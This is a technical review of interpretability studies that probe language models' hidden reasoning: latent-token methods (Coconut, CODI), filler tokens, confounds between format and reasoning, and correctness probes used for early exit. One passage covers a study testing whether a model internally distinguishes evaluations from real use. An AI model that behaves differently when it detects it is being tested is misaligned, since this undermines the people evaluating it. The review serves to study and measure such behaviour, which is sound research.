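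In Zhong and colleagues' proofs, the depth probe is most accurate for shallow statements in the earlier layers and for deep ones in the later layers. Links that span several levels become readable later still. Yu's trained Mistral model shows similar delays. But the proof probes can still read a statement five steps deep because the model is given its text, whereas the Mistral model had to produce the fourth and fifth values itself and did not have enough layers to do so.

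## Experiments on models that reason without writing words

When a model writes out its steps, later positions can copy each intermediate value from the text. Some models instead do extra computation between the question and the answer without writing anything meaningful. If a probe finds an intermediate value at the positions in between, the model can't have copied it from a written step. The probe could still be computing the value itself from copies of the numbers in the question, as in the earlier experiments.

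### Coconut, CODI and filler tokens

Normally, a model turns its last hidden state into a token, and the next position starts from that token's vector. The token is only a small part of what the hidden state contained. Coconut, a method from 2024, skips this step and uses the hidden state itself:

input at position k + 1 = final-layer hidden state at position k

Researchers call these inputs latent tokens or latent thoughts. A marker after the question starts the process, and a second marker ends it after a fixed number of latent tokens, often six. The model then writes its answer. CODI, from 2025, works the same way but first passes each hidden state through a small trained network.

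Coconut and CODI both learn from written solutions, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) explain in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* Coconut starts with a model that writes out its steps, and training gradually replaces these steps with latent tokens. CODI trains one model in two modes, with written steps and with latent tokens, and pushes the hidden states just before the answer to be similar in both.

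Filler tokens, such as a row of dots or a counting sequence placed between the question and the answer, need no special training. The dots are the same for every question, but each has its own hidden states, which attention can fill with information from the question. Unlike latent tokens, filler tokens don't lengthen the longest chain of computation, because information at a dot can only move up through the remaining layers. A latent token sends the last layer's output through all the layers again.

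### A two-step calculation modulo 50

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, used CODI to train a transformer with three layers and six latent tokens. In the simplest version of their task, the model receives three numbers from 1 to 49 and has to compute the following, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 50:

s₂ = x₁x₂ + 1

s₃ = s₂x₃ + 1

For 7, 9 and 3, the intermediate value s₂ is 14 (the remainder of 64), and the answer s₃ is 43.

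Linear probes read s₂ with close to 100% accuracy, compared with 2% for guessing, at all six latent tokens and, starting after the second layer, at the marker before them. The logit lens gave the correct s₂ an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71 at the latent tokens. The probes read the final input, x₃, almost perfectly at its own position in the question but hardly at all at the latent tokens. It became readable again at the end marker, and accuracy was about 85% at the token just before the answer. That token also attends strongly to x₃ in the question, so the model seems to fetch it directly at that point.

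A linear probe given separate copies of x₁ and x₂ couldn't always compute s₂ from them. Both 1 × 1 and 49 × 49 leave a remainder of 1, while 1 × 49 and 49 × 1 leave 49. This is the same pattern as XOR, so no linear rule gets all four right. Running the same probe on an untrained model would be a useful further check.

Liang and Pan also tested whether the model uses s₂. They took two problems with the same x₃ but different values of s₂, and replaced the hidden states at one position in the first problem with those from the second. In a separate experiment, they stopped the token before the answer from attending to any of the latent tokens or markers except one.

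| Position | Swap produces the other problem's answer | Accuracy with only this position available |
|---|---|---|
| Marker before the latent tokens | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Latent token 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| Latent token 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| Latent token 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Latent token 6 | 0% | 28% |
| Marker after the latent tokens | 0% | 4% |

They conclude that s₂ affects the answer mainly through the early positions. This is true when the model runs normally, but the last column shows that latent token 5 can still supply a usable copy of s₂ when the others are blocked. A swap at token 5 probably has no effect because the model can read the original s₂ from earlier latent tokens, whereas a swap at the start changes everything computed afterwards. The test therefore underestimates how much the later copies could contribute.

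### Longer calculations

For three-step calculations, Liang and Pan could usually decode both intermediate values, the first early in the latent tokens and the second near the end marker. In some training runs they could decode only the second. With four or more steps, they could reliably decode only the last intermediate value, or sometimes the last two. The same was true for calculations with 31 steps, and giving the model up to 20 latent tokens made little difference.

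They explain this by how much the earlier steps still affect the result. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 leaves only five possible results (0, 10, 20, 30 and 40), which discards much of the information about earlier steps. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 share a factor with 50 and so map different values to the same result, although 20 of these only halve the number of possible values. A model can therefore sometimes do well by relying mostly on the last few inputs, and finding the last intermediate value doesn't show that the model computed all the earlier ones.

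If the modulus is a prime number such as 41, no multiplier merges values, and the answer depends on every input. Even the last intermediate value was then no longer readable at the latent tokens. But the model had mostly failed to learn the task. On sequences of up to 32 numbers, its accuracy was 8.7% for modulus 41 and 44.0% for modulus 50, while a model trained to write its steps scored 100% on both. One would expect the value to be missing in a model that can't do the calculation, so its absence is not evidence of another, hidden method.

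A full chain can be easier to find outside the latent tokens. In a three-layer model that answered directly, each running value was readable at the next number in the question, a kind of position Yu did not probe. A five-layer version showed almost no such trace.

### Looking for the expected steps

Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for complete solutions to school-level word problems. They trained GPT-2 Small and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters using both Coconut and CODI. One problem was to find how long someone spends on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. In the Coconut version of GPT-2, the logit lens showed the results of the three steps (30, 40 and 70) in order as top tokens at the latent positions, with other tokens in between.

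To test this on more than a thousand problems, they took the ten highest-scoring tokens at each latent position and searched for the numbers in a known solution. The numbers used in a step had to appear either before its result or in the question. The search ignored operators such as "+" and "×" because these rarely appeared. The lens recovers the results of steps much more often than the notation, even though the written solutions used in training contained both. The operators could still be present in a form that the lens can't detect.

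| Solutions searched for | Found |
|---|---|
| Correct solution, model answered correctly (Coconut, GPT-2) | 93% |
| Correct solution, model answered correctly (other three models) | 65–71% |
| Correct solution, model answered incorrectly | 24–36% |
| Best of five solutions to other problems | 2–8% |

Without numbers from the question, the first figure falls to 65% and the second to between 8% and 17%. Most of the models therefore store the results in their latent tokens but don't copy the original numbers there from the question.

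The method itself produces part of the gap between right and wrong answers, because the search also requires the correct final answer to be among the model's top ten tokens at the position where it writes its answer. The correct answer is always among them when the model is right, but only 47–56% of the time when it is wrong. The same requirement would reject most solutions to other problems before the search reached the latent tokens, so the 2–8% baseline is easier to beat than it looks.

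A second experiment avoids this problem by changing numbers in the question. If a latent token appears to hold 22 − 5 = 17, replacing the 22 with another number should change the 17 accordingly. Dilgren and Wiegreffe made three such changes for each proposed step. In the Coconut version of GPT-2, they could assemble a full solution for 93% of correct answers if each step had to pass one test, and for 67% if it had to pass all three. The stricter figure is more informative because a false step can pass a single test, as 5 + 22 − 10 = 17 did in one of their examples. The result shows that the decoded numbers change as the calculation predicts, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that it doesn't show that the model uses them.

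Longer solutions were harder to find, as in the modular task. For the same model, the first search found 99% of two-step solutions but 38% of five-step ones.

### Whether the models need their latent tokens

Dilgren and Wiegreffe then inserted the end marker early, forcing the models to answer with fewer latent tokens. On the logic puzzles in PrOntoQA and the similar ProsQA, the models almost always gave their usual answer even with no latent tokens. On the word problems, the answer settled after 23 to 69% of the latent tokens on average, depending on the model.

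They also replaced every latent token with its average over many problems, which removes any information specific to the current problem. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points on the puzzles but fell by 5.8 to 31.5 points on the word problems. The puzzle result is evidence against the proposal that Coconut solves ProsQA by exploring several paths at once with its latent tokens. Concurrent work that they cite found this kind of search in models trained from scratch, but not in existing models fine-tuned to use latent tokens.

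Even on word problems, a model may depend on latent tokens only because of how it was trained. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could also answer directly, latent tokens changed accuracy by −2.4 to +5.9 points compared with direct answers. Written steps were more accurate than latent tokens in all four models, by 3.5 to 29.3 points.

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) give the most favorable account in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, describing latent vectors as compressed, faithful versions of reasoning steps. They trained a linear map from latent vectors to the hidden states at the ends of the corresponding written steps. The map raised the cosine similarity between the two, a measure of how closely their directions agree, by 0.61. But the two kinds of vector initially lie in different regions, so a map could raise the similarity a lot by learning the average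 position of the written steps. Training the map on latent vectors and written steps from different problems would show how much of the increase depends on the reasoning.

Chang and colleagues' interventions support the account less. Removing all the latent vectors changed 10.7% of answers, and replacing them with those from another problem changed only 2.5%. Doing the same with written steps changed 95.0%. If the latent vectors contained the solution and the model relied on it, swapping in another problem's solution should have changed more answers. Chang and colleagues still see a transfer of reasoning plans, because their directional score was higher for latent vectors (48.3%) than for written steps (30.0%). If this score is the share of cases in which the output moved toward the other problem's answer, 48.3% is about chance level.

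Edits aimed at a particular answer were more successful, changing up to 24.1% of outputs. They show that the vectors can influence the output, but not what the vectors contain during normal use. Random edits of the same size would help to separate the two. Versions of these interventions also improved benchmark accuracy in every setting, though the gains for any one model were small (0.4 to 1.8 points).

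Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, conclude the opposite, that Coconut's latent tokens are placeholders. They fine-tuned four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on PrOntoQA and swapped latent tokens between multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU. This changed 8 to 23% of answers, compared with 53 to 75% when they swapped written reasoning. In LLaMA 3 8B, accuracy was 60.9% before the latent swap and 61.0% after.

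They also pushed the models' hidden states along directions that a probe associated with harmful requests. This had the intended effect on 12 to 58% of answers when applied to written reasoning, and on no more than 10% when applied to latent tokens. The experiment tests whether latent tokens control how the model responds to harmful requests, which they may not do even if they help with arithmetic. The swapping experiment is more relevant, but it combines training on puzzles that need no latent tokens with exam questions that often depend on recall. It shows that these models can answer without relying on their latent tokens, but it doesn't rule out that latent tokens sometimes carry reasoning.

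Results depend on the task even when the method stays the same. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set one latent vector at a time to zero in Coconut and CODI models with up to 4 billion parameters.

| Study | Task | Change to the latent tokens | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilgren and Wiegreffe | Word problems | Replace all with averages | Accuracy falls by 5.8 to 31.5 points |
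| Dilgren and Wiegreffe | Logic puzzles | Replace all with averages | Accuracy changes by at most 0.2 points |
| Li and colleagues | Word problems | Set one to zero | 10–20% of answers or more change in several models |
| Li and colleagues | Everyday knowledge | Set one to zero | Mostly under 10% of answers change |
| Zhang and colleagues | Exam questions | Swap between questions | 8–23% of answers change |

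These results are compatible because models use latent tokens more for calculations than for tasks they can solve while reading the question. The strong effects in the modular task fit this pattern, since that small model had to learn the calculation from scratch.

The results conflict over how much word problems depend on the content of latent tokens. If Chang and colleagues ran their swaps on word problems, which make up most of their evaluation, the 2.5% figure is hard to reconcile with the drops of up to 31.5 points from averaging. Model size may explain some of the difference. Chang and colleagues used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues found that stronger models were less sensitive to losing a latent vector. Running both tests on the same models would show whether size is the reason.

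Li and colleagues also found that changing a written step mainly affected the next step, while changing a latent token often affected much later tokens rather than the next one. So even when models use their latent tokens, the tokens don't necessarily correspond to written steps in order.

### Computation across rows of dots

Coconut and CODI learn from written solutions, which may be why their latent tokens contain recognizable steps. Filler tokens offer a way to look for such steps without that training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested two very large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on short problems. One type asks for the sum of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Another is a small system of equations with meaningless variable names:

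ab = 51; da = 2ab − 21; what is 3da − 79?

Here da is 81 and the answer is 164. Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy on the equations from 31.1% to 61.0%, and Kimi's from 18.4% to 36.4%. The gain on the sum of two facts was smaller, from 21.1% to 24.1% for DeepSeek. Dots, numbers and letters worked about equally well, but filler placed before the question did not help.

In the two-fact problems, the logit lens showed the first fact early in the row of dots and the second later. When the model answered correctly, their sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered incorrectly, the facts still appeared but the sum did not. Brauer and colleagues take this to mean that the model retrieved the facts but failed to add them. But they searched only for the correct sum, so a model that added the numbers wrongly would have produced the same result.

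They also built a decoder that needs no labels. It applies the logit lens at every dot in the second half of the layers, subtracts the average over all examples, and adds up the scores for each token. They then give the top 50 tokens, without the question, to another language model, the judge, which predicts what the first model was computing. The table gives the results for problems the first model answered correctly.

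| Value to recover | Model | In the top two tokens | In the better judge's top two guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 94.3% |
| Both facts in a sum | DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 82.3% |
| Both facts in a sum | Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 90.0% |
| Name of a city or element | DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 92.7% |
| Name of a city or element | Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 90.2% |
| Middle value in the equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% |

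The judge's figures overstate how much computation the decoder recovers. If "tungsten" is in the list, the judge can supply the atomic number 74 itself, and the word may be copied from the question. Brauer and colleagues tested this by replacing the two correct numbers in the list with random ones. The judge still identified both correct numbers in 39.2% of cases for DeepSeek and 28.2% for Kimi. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the judge selects candidates from the list rather than generating them, but in these cases it must have generated the numbers.

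The equations are better evidence of reasoning content. The value 81 doesn't appear in the question and can't be guessed from the variable names, and the judge adds almost nothing. The decoder also has no trained probe that could do the arithmetic.

Brauer and colleagues also tested whether the model uses this information by replacing what attention reads at the dots with the corresponding data from another problem. On problems with one fact and 100 dots, the other problem's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the possible outputs, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time, compared with 6.4% on the equations.

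For sums of two facts, replacing the whole row of dots moved the other problem's answer up by 70 places. Replacing only the 12 positions where the first fact was most readable moved it up by 65 places, while replacing the other 41 moved it up by 12. The first fact therefore influences the answer mainly from the positions where the logit lens can read it, unlike the later copies of s₂ in the modular task.

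## Tests of whether a probe reads the task's format

Some studies probe for a kind of reasoning instead of a particular value. They usually take examples of each kind from a different benchmark (a standard collection of test questions), so each kind also has its own layout, vocabulary and subject matter. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) copied this design in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* to show how misleading it can be.

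They gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three benchmarks and named the kind of reasoning, or "mode", after the benchmark's purpose.

| Benchmark | Task | Mode | Answer options | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 | Find what follows from a passage | Deductive | 4 | 73.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | Answer a school science question | Inductive | 4 | 93.6% |
| αNLI | Choose the better explanation of two observations | Abductive | 2 | 91.2% |

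A logistic probe on the hidden state at the prompt's last token identified the mode with 100% accuracy at layer 32 of 40. A second probe, trained to identify the benchmark, necessarily also scored 100%, because the two sets of labels differ only in name.

Sahoo and colleagues then tried to remove the format from the hidden states. They fitted a ridge regression (a linear regression that penalises large weights) to predict each hidden state from the benchmark's name, the number of options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction (residualisation) and trained a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and they concluded that format explains the entire separation.

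### Why the accuracy had to fall to chance

Each benchmark has only one mode, so a regression that includes the benchmark's name also includes the mode. In the invented example below, the first coordinate of the hidden state reflects the kind of reasoning and the second reflects only the format.

| Mode | Two hidden states | Class mean | After subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive | (5, 3), (7, 5) | (6, 4) | (−1, −1), (1, 1) |
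| Inductive | (2, 3), (4, 5) | (3, 4) | (−1, −1), (1, 1) |
| Abductive | (−1, 1), (1, 3) | (0, 2) | (−1, −1), (1, 1) |

Before the subtraction, the first coordinate separates all three modes. Afterwards the classes are identical, although the reasoning information was real.

In real data the remainders would differ from class to class, but they would still average zero within each class, so a logistic probe could not use them to tell the classes apart. As in the XOR example, the slope of the probe's loss is zero when all its weights are zero, here because each class's remainders sum to zero. Its training loss is therefore lowest when it gives each mode a probability of one third. Adding the option count and response length to the regression changes individual remainders but leaves the class averages at zero. The ridge penalty leaves small differences between the averages, apparently too small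 for the probe to use.

The fall to chance would therefore have happened whatever the hidden states contained. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that including the benchmark's name may remove genuine signal, and suggest removing only the option count and response length. That would be a fairer test, but accuracy would probably stay high, since a probe could tell LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly even though both have four options. High accuracy wouldn't show that the probe reads mode, because the two benchmarks also differ in vocabulary and topic. No regression can separate mode from format in this dataset. Random-label control tasks wouldn't help, since they test what a probe can memorise and the problem here is in the data.

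The same objection applies to their claim that format explains the shape of the three clusters. They estimated that the deductive states vary along about 21 dimensions, the inductive ones along 28 and the abductive ones along 34. Removing the class means subtracts the same vector from every state in a cluster, which doesn't change the distances within it, so it can't account for these differences. The differences may still come from format, but the residual analysis gives no evidence that they do.

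One of their figures also looks too low, which would understate their case. They report that a classifier given only the number of options identifies the mode 33.3% of the time. All 250 two-option questions are abductive, and the 500 four-option questions divide evenly between the other two modes. A rule that answers "abductive" for two options and "deductive" for four gets 500 of the 750 right, or 66.7%. A classifier that always gives the same answer scores 33.3%, so theirs apparently did not use the number of options.

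### Steering and the model's written reasoning

Sahoo and colleagues also tested whether the separation affects what the model does. They took the direction from one mode's mean to another's and added it to the hidden states at layer 32 while the model retried up to 15 questions it had got wrong. It then answered 40.0% correctly, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions of the same length. Five of the random directions did at least as well, which gives:

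p = (5 + 1) / (20 + 1) = 0.286

This is weak evidence that the direction has no effect. If the model retried all 15 questions, 40.0% is six correct answers, about one more than the random average. The direction would have had to beat all 20 random ones to pass the usual threshold of 0.05, and even then p would have been 0.048. It is also unclear why pushing a deductive question towards the inductive mode should correct the answer, even if the direction did control the mode.

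A third analysis compared the model's written reasoning with short descriptions of the three modes. The closest description matched the intended mode in 42.5% of cases, and Sahoo and colleagues infer that the model uses largely the same strategy throughout. But if the figure covers all 750 answers, it is about five standard errors above the 33.3% expected by chance. The agreement might come from the topics of the questions, and the descriptions might be too crude to detect a real difference in strategy, so the result is weak evidence for or against such a difference.

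Their practical advice is better supported than their conclusion. Researchers who probe across datasets should report how accurately the same probe identifies the dataset, and should compare any steering effect with that of random directions. Their experiment shows that 100% probe accuracy can't establish that a model represents modes of reasoning, but it doesn't show that the model lacks such representations.

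### Comparing a probe with the text alone

One way to reduce the problem is to take all the examples from the same kind of task and give a simple classifier only the text. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, did this for the steps models write while solving math problems. GPT-5 divided the written solutions into short spans and gave each one of eight labels: extracting given information, translating words into a formula, splitting the problem into parts, recalling a rule, deduction, algebra, arithmetic, or stating the final answer.

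The table compares a linear probe with two baselines. The position-only baseline used only a span's position in the solution. The text-only baseline used word counts, with or without extra weight on distinctive words, and the table gives the better of the two versions. The scores are average AUROCs for distinguishing one operation from the other seven.

| Model | Position only | Text only | Hidden states | Gain over text |
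|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 | 0.088 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.708 | 0.854 | 0.895 | 0.041 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 | 0.097 |

The words of a span thus provide most of the information needed to identify the operation, and the hidden states add a moderate amount. A span's position alone doesn't explain the probe's performance, since the Qwen3-8B probe still scored between 0.916 and 0.973 when Jeong and colleagues compared only spans from similar points in the solutions.

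The text-only baseline is weaker than it could be, though. Word counts ignore word order, and the classifier was given only the span itself, whereas the hidden states also contain information from all the earlier text. In another experiment, Jeong and colleagues stopped the first token of each span from attending to the 30 tokens before it, and the probe's score for the correct operation fell. The probe evidently relies partly on earlier text, so a fair baseline needs that text too, along with the span's position. A classifier with all of this information might match the probe's score.

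Another control compares the hidden states at common words, such as "the", "so" and "that", which occur in spans with different labels. In Qwen3-8B, the hidden states at these words were mixed together in the early layers but separated by operation in the middle layers. The identity of the current word can't explain this separation, but other words could, because attention has already brought information about them to that position. A stricter test would keep the whole span the same and change only its role. For example, "So x = 3" can repeat a value given in the problem or report a new deduction, depending on what came before.

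Jeong and colleagues come closer to testing this by comparing pairs of spans. They asked whether the probe scores a span more like one that has the same operation in different words, or more like one that has a different operation in similar words. The median favoured the shared operation for all eight labels. But the 95% confidence intervals for recall, algebra and arithmetic included zero, so the evidence is weakest for some of the operations closest to calculation.

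The labels limit what these comparisons can show, because GPT-5 assigned them by reading the text. It agreed with the majority of human annotators on 64 of 84 spans. A probe that predicts these labels detects what a written step appears to be doing, which goes beyond its symbols but does not establish what the model calculated. For example, recognising "10 − 3 = 6" as arithmetic does not show whether the model computed 7. The probes also worked nearly as well on steps containing factual errors (0.955) as on steps without them (0.971).

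### Crossing reasoning with format

The confound in Sahoo and colleagues' data has a simple algebraic form. Suppose the average hidden state for reasoning type i in format j is:

hᵢⱼ = m + rᵢ + fⱼ

Here m is common to all texts, rᵢ depends on the reasoning and fⱼ on the format. If type 1 occurs only in format 1 and type 2 only in format 2, the difference between the classes is:

h₁₁ − h₂₂ = (r₁ − r₂) + (f₁ − f₂)

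The data give only the sum, which could come entirely from either part. If both types occur in both formats, the format terms cancel:

(h₁₁ + h₁₂)/2 − (h₂₁ + h₂₂)/2 = r₁ − r₂

A small arithmetic dataset of this kind could contain:

| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Add first | (2 + 3) × 4 | Add two and three, then multiply by four |
| Multiply first | 2 + (3 × 4) | Multiply three by four, then add two |

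Each column has the same format and different reasoning, and each row has the same reasoning in different notation. A probe trained only on problems written in symbols might rely on where the bracket opens, which would not help with problems written in words. Training the probe on one format and testing it on the other is therefore a harder test than averaging, and it also detects when the model stores the same reasoning differently in each format.

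*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) applied a crossed design to a different question, whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct distinguishes a test from ordinary use. Earlier studies had trained probes on benchmark questions and user requests, which look very different. Devbunova added conversational prompts as stand-ins for informal tests and had another model rewrite user requests as benchmark questions.

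| Prompt | Intended label | Called a test by the usual probe | Called a test by a probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational prompt | Test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User request | Ordinary use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User request rewritten as a benchmark question | Ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe, trained only on the first and third groups, responded almost entirely to layout. Rewriting requests in a formal tone without changing their layout hardly affected it. Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the intended distinction. However, her design separates the label from layout but not from the source of the prompts, because both groups of ordinary requests came from ShareGPT and the test prompts came from other collections. The second probe could have learned to recognise ShareGPT's topics instead.

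### The same reasoning in different notations

Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, tested more directly whether a probe depends on notation. They used a program to generate problems for 18 reasoning concepts, such as modular arithmetic and transitive ordering, writing each problem in English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and structured steps from the same specification. They then trained a linear probe to identify the concept in one form and tested it on another. Across five models, accuracy ranged from 32.7% to 60.3%, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

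The form still influenced the hidden states more than the concept did. Whether two texts shared a form correlated with the similarity of their states at 0.43 to 0.53, while the best correlation for a shared concept was between 0.10 and 0.20. A probe trained on a single form could therefore rely on notation, but the transfer shows that it also learned something common to the forms.

That common element may not be reasoning. Each concept had only three problems, and each problem kept the same numbers in all six forms, so the probe could have recognised some concepts by their numbers. Leaving one problem out of training and testing on its other forms would prevent this. The texts also included their conclusions, so the models didn't have to work them out. The result is best read as evidence that the models represent a problem's subject partly independently of its notation.

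Yuan and Su also looked for the part of the hidden state that the forms share. They found ten directions along which the concepts differ, and replaced the state's values along only those directions with values from another form of the same concept. The model's ten most likely next tokens stayed 90 to 96% the same, compared with 44 to 56% when they replaced the whole state. They take this as evidence that the ten directions carry the shared reasoning. But a smaller change normally disrupts the output less, and values from the same concept should leave the output unchanged if the method works. It would be more convincing to insert values from a different concept and check whether the output changes to match that concept.

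Finding the answer with a separate probe for each notation is weaker evidence than finding it with one probe that transfers between them. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) uses separate probes on a model that runs the same layers repeatedly. On a symbolic version of the task, the probe identified the upcoming answer among 40 possibilities 10.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for a control. On a verbal version, accuracy was only 0.8 percentage points above a baseline based on answer frequency. Both effects are small, and the separate probes could be using different information.

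Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, followed hidden states through whole arguments instead of examining single states. They had GPT-5 write 30 logical structures, each with 8 to 16 steps, on 20 topics and in four languages. They averaged the final-layer hidden states over each step, then compared these averages, the changes from one step to the next, and the curvature of the path, calculated from the circle through three points. For Qwen3 0.6B, the table gives cosine similarities for states and changes, and correlations for curvature.

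| Property | Same logic | Same topic | Same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Changes between steps | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Curvature | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Changes, with steps shuffled | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Curvature, with steps shuffled | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The states mainly reflect the language, while the changes and the curvature depend more on the logic. Five other models with up to 8 billion parameters showed a similar pattern. A researcher who probed only the states could easily miss the logic that the arguments share.

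Two versions of one argument structure share the order of their sentence types as well as their logic. If the third step begins with "suppose" and the fourth with "therefore", those steps are likely to begin the same way on every topic and, in translation, in every language. Such patterns could produce similar changes between hidden states even if the model isn't following the argument. Shuffling the steps disrupts both the sentence order and the logic, so it can't separate their effects. A test that kept the connectives but altered a premise so that the conclusion no longer followed would separate them.

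### Different reasoning in the same format

Syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion, allow this kind of change. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) used 1,280 syllogisms covering all 64 standard patterns of premises. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the conclusion is true. For instance, "some dogs are cats" is false, but it follows from "all canines are cats" and "all canines are dogs". Half of the conclusions were true and half were false, so validity could not be judged from content.

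Sahoo and colleagues studied Qwen3-14B, which correctly classified 97.3% of valid arguments with true conclusions but only 60.9% of those with false conclusions. When it wrote out its reasoning first, the second figure rose to 92.5%.

Bertolazzi and colleagues took the average hidden state just before the model answered "valid" and subtracted the average just before it answered "invalid". Adding or subtracting this vector in the late layers reversed nearly all judgements. They found a second vector for true and false statements in the same way. The two vectors had a cosine similarity between 0.53 and 0.64, and adding the truth vector also changed judgements of validity. A probe for validity trained on ordinary arguments could therefore be largely reading whether the conclusion is true.

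Their labels partly undo the crossed design, because they grouped the arguments by the model's answers instead of by actual validity. If the model answers "valid" more often when the conclusion is true, the "valid" group contains more true conclusions, so the difference between the groups includes truth. This can't explain all of the similarity, which was at least 0.53 even when Qwen3-14B reasoned in writing and its answers hardly depended on truth. Some of the similarity may also arise because "valid" and "true" are both affirmative answers. Two control tasks, including one that involved telling broader terms from narrower ones, gave much lower similarities, but their answers aren't yes-or-no in the same way.

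Short word problems separate notation from reasoning most clearly. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) varies the operation and the notation independently. In one pair of problems, both use the numbers 5 and 3, but someone buys things in the first and eats them in the second, so the answers are 8 and 2. Other problems replace the numbers with the letters x and y. The operation is never written as a symbol, so it is reasoning content under the definition used here.

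One study applied the logit lens and activation patching to the last token of the prompt in Llama-3 8B, which had to answer directly. Information about the operation reached that token at around layers 13 and 14, the numbers reached it at layers 15 and 16, and the calculation began at about layer 18. The researchers then inserted a hidden state from a subtraction problem with x and y into an addition problem with 5 and 3. In the paper's example, the model's answer changed from 8 to 2.

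The inserted state can't have contained the answer, 2, because its source had no numbers. It must have carried information about subtraction, which the model then applied to the 5 and 3, even though they were in a different notation from the source. Decoding the operation with a probe wouldn't show whether the model uses it, but this intervention shows that it does at the layers in question.

The problems had only one or two steps, and a single verb was often enough to identify the operation. The model might have learned that "eats" goes with subtraction without working out the situation. Problems in which the verb suggests the wrong operation would test this. For example, if someone has 5 apples after eating 3, finding the original number requires addition, so a hidden state that still encoded subtraction would reflect the verb, not the situation.

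## Correctness probes trained on one task and applied to others

Most probes for reasoning content work only on the kind of problem they were built for. A probe that detects whether the variable B equals 5, for example, doesn't apply to a logic puzzle or a trivia question, which has no such variable. Correctness, however, means the same thing on any task with checkable answers, so a researcher can train a correctness probe on one task and apply it unchanged to the same model on another. Most tests of task transfer therefore use correctness as the label.

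Correctness is reasoning content because the text doesn't state whether an answer is correct. But a probe may still predict it from the notation. Models make more mistakes with long numbers, so a probe that detects the number of digits will predict many arithmetic errors without any information about the answer. Testing the probe on a different task, such as trivia, helps rule out such shortcuts because counting digits doesn't help there, but it can't rule out cues that many tasks share, such as the difficulty of the question.

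### Judging answers in a reasoning trace

Reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought, often give an answer, write that it may be wrong, and try again. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested whether a probe can identify which of these answers are correct. They call these "intermediate answers", but each one answers the whole problem and is not an intermediate value.

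Zhang and colleagues split each reasoning trace into chunks, starting a new chunk at paragraphs that contain words such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively". Another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, found the answer in each chunk and compared it with the correct one. The probe read the last layer's hidden state at the chunk's final token and estimated the probability p that the answer is right. They tried both linear probes and small networks with one hidden layer, and from the ten probes with the best validation accuracy they kept the smallest, which was linear for 15 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset.

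The datasets were GSM8K, the harder math problems of MATH, the competition problems of AIME, and KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic puzzles. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, probes tested on new problems from their own dataset had AUROCs of 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on KnowLogic. They were also well calibrated, so about 80% of the answers given a probability of 0.8 were correct. Their expected calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual share of correct answers, was between 0.03 and 0.10.

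Calibration matters because Zhang and colleagues used the probe to decide when to stop the model's reasoning, a technique called early exit. They went through each trace answer by answer and cut it off as soon as p exceeded a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the Llama model used 24% fewer tokens on MATH and got 88.2% of the problems right, compared with 88.6% when it finished every trace, a difference of about two problems in the 500-problem test set. A threshold of 0.9 reduced token use by 19% without lowering accuracy.

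Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe at a similar total length, so the probe detects more than how far the trace has progressed.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode whether an answer is correct but don't use this information efficiently. The savings show that an outside classifier can make good use of it. It is less clear how the model itself uses it, because they did not intervene on the hidden states. The probe also reads the state from which the model produces its next token, and a chunk usually ends just before a paragraph containing "wait" or a similar word. The probe may therefore be detecting, in part, whether the model is about to check its answer. If so, the model already uses the information, but its threshold of certainty for stopping is higher than the probe's.

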